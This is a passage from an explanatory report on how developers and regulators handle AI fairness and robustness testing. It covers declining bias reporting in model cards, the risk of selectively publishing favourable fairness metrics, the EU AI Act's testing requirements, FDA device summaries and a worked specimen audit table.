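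Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. This gap exaggerates how much less developers report, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics. A study with nothing to report would rarely have entered the sample, while a developer's report with nothing on a topic scored 0. The 0.77 seems to include results that developers published after release, because the quarterly figures give an average of only 0.56 for the 186 release reports.

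Those quarterly figures, combined by year and weighted by the number of models, show how reporting on the two topics closest to bias testing has changed:

| Release year | Models | Bias and stereotypes | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Every average is below the score for a vague mention. Bias reporting declined, and the researchers saw the same trend within companies, so a changing mix of developers cannot fully explain it. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest. The average for bias rose to 1.09 in the last quarter covered, the highest since early 2023, but that figure comes from only 11 models, so it is too early to call it a recovery.

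The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profit organisations that develop models. One person at a company said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Others gave reasons such as a shortage of staff and the lack of good tests for a problem that depends heavily on context. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each reason is.

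Reuel and colleagues scored whether developers disclosed results, not whether the tests were sound. A card that fully described a weak benchmark could get a 3. A near-zero BBQ score would count as a concrete result even though it is weak evidence of how the model ranks job applicants.

### Sixty results to choose from

A developer who calculates five metrics at three thresholds, for each of four ways of dividing people into groups, has 60 results. The model card format does not prevent the developer from publishing only the best one.

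Medical developers have even more fairness metrics to choose from. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, screened 820 records and found 62 metrics in 41 studies. More than half require a classification threshold. Only 18 were designed for health care, and only one, the net benefit for each subgroup, measures clinical usefulness.

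A developer's choice of metric can hide a large gap between groups. In the invented example with groups A and B, a developer who published only the true positive rate would report no gap, although the selection rates differ by 22.5 percentage points.

Choosing which result to publish also lets a developer benefit from chance. Suppose the true gap is 8 points in all 60 results, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest observed gap would be about 1 point. The developer gains less in practice, because the same people appear in many of the results. But even with only ten independent results, the smallest gap would be about 3.4 points, less than half the true one.

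*One Model Many Scores* (2024), by Jan Simson and colleagues, showed that a single fixed model could get very different fairness scores depending on how they evaluated it. A developer could therefore report only the favorable scores, though there is little direct evidence that developers do this. New York's hiring audits suggest that selective reporting may happen, since nearly all the published ones passed the four-fifths rule while most employers published nothing.

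The evidence is better for tests of general ability. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. Developers could choose which scores to make public. The ranking's operator disputed parts of the analysis. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 10 points and the developer publishes only the best, that score will be about 20 points too high on average.

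Medicine's remedy is to fix the analysis in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. The drop from 57% to 8% suggests that registration made a difference, though other things may also have changed around 2000.

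In an audit plan, the tester would name the metrics, groups, threshold and smallest gap that matters before anyone sees the results. The plan should still allow further analysis, because some of the most useful findings are surprises. For example, the radiologist reviewing missed collapsed lungs would not have learned from a plan to look for chest drains. Readers should be able to use the plan to tell which results the tester promised to report and which turned up later, since the later ones need checking on new data.

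### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main testing duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the new date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028.

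Once they apply, the duties that bear most on bias and robustness tests are these:

- Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the amended wording, also requires data that are "sufficiently representative" and take account of the setting where people will use the system.
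- The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and keep it throughout its life, under the European Commission's *Article 15*. If it continues to learn after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed into later training.
- Testing must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and take place before release, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*.
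- The instructions for customers must state the expected accuracy, the metrics and any known circumstances that could affect them. The European Commission's *Article 13* adds performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".
- A technical file must contain dated and signed test reports, metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, accuracy for specific groups and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system, as the European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out.

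The Act's requirement to define metrics before testing is its closest equivalent to a registered analysis plan. An inspector could compare the date of the plan with the dates on the test reports. But the Act doesn't require the provider to deposit the plan anywhere, and a provider could write a new one after a disappointing test.

The Act sets no metric or pass mark. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that providers therefore have to choose the metrics, decide how to weigh them against each other, pick the data to measure them on and set the acceptable level. Each choice can change which model looks best. The paper gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy, which is not very informative because the disease is so rare.

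The Commission defines "accuracy" in the Act as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, not as the share of right answers. This is sensible because a hospital and a bank need different measures, but it makes a breach hard to prove. In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance.

"Robustness" is similarly broad. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets it as resilience against disruptions to performance. The Act doesn't list which changes to test, so the provider of a medical imaging model might test it on blurred images but never at a second hospital. The rule that data must suit the place of use could be a stronger argument for testing at a new site than the robustness rule.

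Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as a reason for changing the law. By October 2026 the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

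The most important standard for bias tests is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft for November 2026 and describes its scope as concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. This includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their ...", which could give companies a large say in what counts as unwanted bias. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notes that the planned accuracy standard covers every sector, so it is unlikely to set a limit on missed melanomas. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to guide procedure and leave the hard choices to providers.

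The July amendment does help with one practical obstacle, the lack of group labels. European data law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin and health. The new *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. Auditors in Europe may therefore have less need to guess people's backgrounds from names and addresses.

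Much of this evidence will stay out of public view, because the technical file is for authorities and official assessors and the instructions are for customers. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their audit results, but it requires little beyond impact ratios.

### Medical devices in the United States

Public summaries of AI medical devices often omit subgroup results too. Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. They found clinical performance studies for 505. Those studies gave data by sex for 145 devices (16% of the 903) and addressed age groups for 117 (13%).

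Even fewer summaries report race. In a 2024 review of 692 devices, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries contain, but a hospital choosing between two products usually sees only the summaries.

In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the FDA recommended that device manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups with confidence intervals, and included a sample model card. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to a device, including how it will test each change. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks a slower review.

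### A specimen report

A useful report can be short. The example below uses the same invented model and two groups of 1,000 people. Suppose the model screens benefit claims, a "yes" sends a claim to an investigator, and the outcome is an overpayment. Brackets show 95% intervals. The last column gives the minimum detectable difference, which here is how far group B's true rate would have to be below group A's for the test to detect the gap 80% of the time.

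| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap, A minus B (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 300 of 500, 60% (55.6 to 64.2) | 120 of 200, 60% (53.1 to 66.5) | 0 (−8.0 to 8.0) | 12 |
| Precision | 300 of 375, 80% (75.7 to 83.7) | 120 of 150, 80% (72.9 to 85.6) | 0 (−7.6 to 7.6) | 12 |
| False positive rate | 75 of 500, 15% (12.1 to 18.4) | 30 of 800, 3.75% (2.6 to 5.3) | 11.25 (7.9 to 14.6) | 5 |
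| Accuracy | 725 of 1,000, 72.5% (69.7 to 75.2) | 890 of 1,000, 89% (86.9 to 90.8) | −16.5 (−19.9 to −13.1) | 6 |
| Selection rate | 375 of 1,000, 37.5% (34.6 to 40.5) | 150 of 1,000, 15% (12.9 to 17.3) | 22.5 (18.8 to 26.2) | 6 |

The model looks perfectly fair on true positive rate and precision, but the intervals show that this result is weakly supported, because these measures rest on the least data. A test of this size would miss a true 8-point gap in the true positive rate about half the time. The evidence for the gaps that count against the model is much stronger.

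The remaining lines describe the test. Each would have revealed a failure in a real or simulated system, or at least given reason to suspect one.

| Line | Specimen entry | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Overpayment found in a full review of all 2,000 claims, flagged or not | Health software that predicted cost instead of illness; Amsterdam's missing outcomes for people it never flagged |
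| Threshold | 0.50, fixed before the test | A police face search that was 99.9% accurate with no threshold but very unequal at 0.80 |
| Data source and date | One office, one type of benefit, January to June 2025 | Epic's early sepsis figures, which came from three sites; pymetrics' pooled ratio, which mixed many jobs |
| Model version | 2.3, unchanged since the test | Language models that providers replaced while an audit was still in use |
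| Groups not tested | Disability and language not recorded; only 14 true cases among people over 70 in group B | Patients with limited English, whom none of 73 medical fairness studies had tested |
| Shift tested | Second office, same model and threshold: 130 of 250 true cases found in group A, 41 of 100 in group B | X-ray models whose fairness in Boston did not carry over to other hospitals |
| Analysis plan | Filed before the test; all planned results shown | A favourable result picked from 60 |

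The counts in the main table also let a reader calculate measures the developer left out, such as the false positive rates that Amsterdam did not try to balance. The minimum detectable differences show when a "not significant" result is very weak evidence of no difference, as it was for age in the audit of simulated patients.

At the second office, the model found 52% of true cases in group A and 41% in group B. The interval for that 11-point gap runs from −0.5 to 22.5 points, so the right label is "unresolved".

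The outcome line in a real report should be longer than a few words. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want audits to report who chose the objective, name any stand-in measure and explain why it represents the real goal. If the health software's developer had been required to explain why it used cost as a measure of illness, someone might have asked whether equally ill patients cost the same.

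The EU's technical file would cover several of these lines, including the version, the test data and accuracy by group. It does not explicitly require confidence intervals or minimum detectable differences, and without them an authority can't tell whether a test found no gap because the model is fair or because the sample was too small to show one. Developers also have little reason to publish the full set voluntarily. Unless both have to fill in the same table, a developer who publishes a 22.5-point gap will look worse than a rival with the same model who publishes only the true positive rate.
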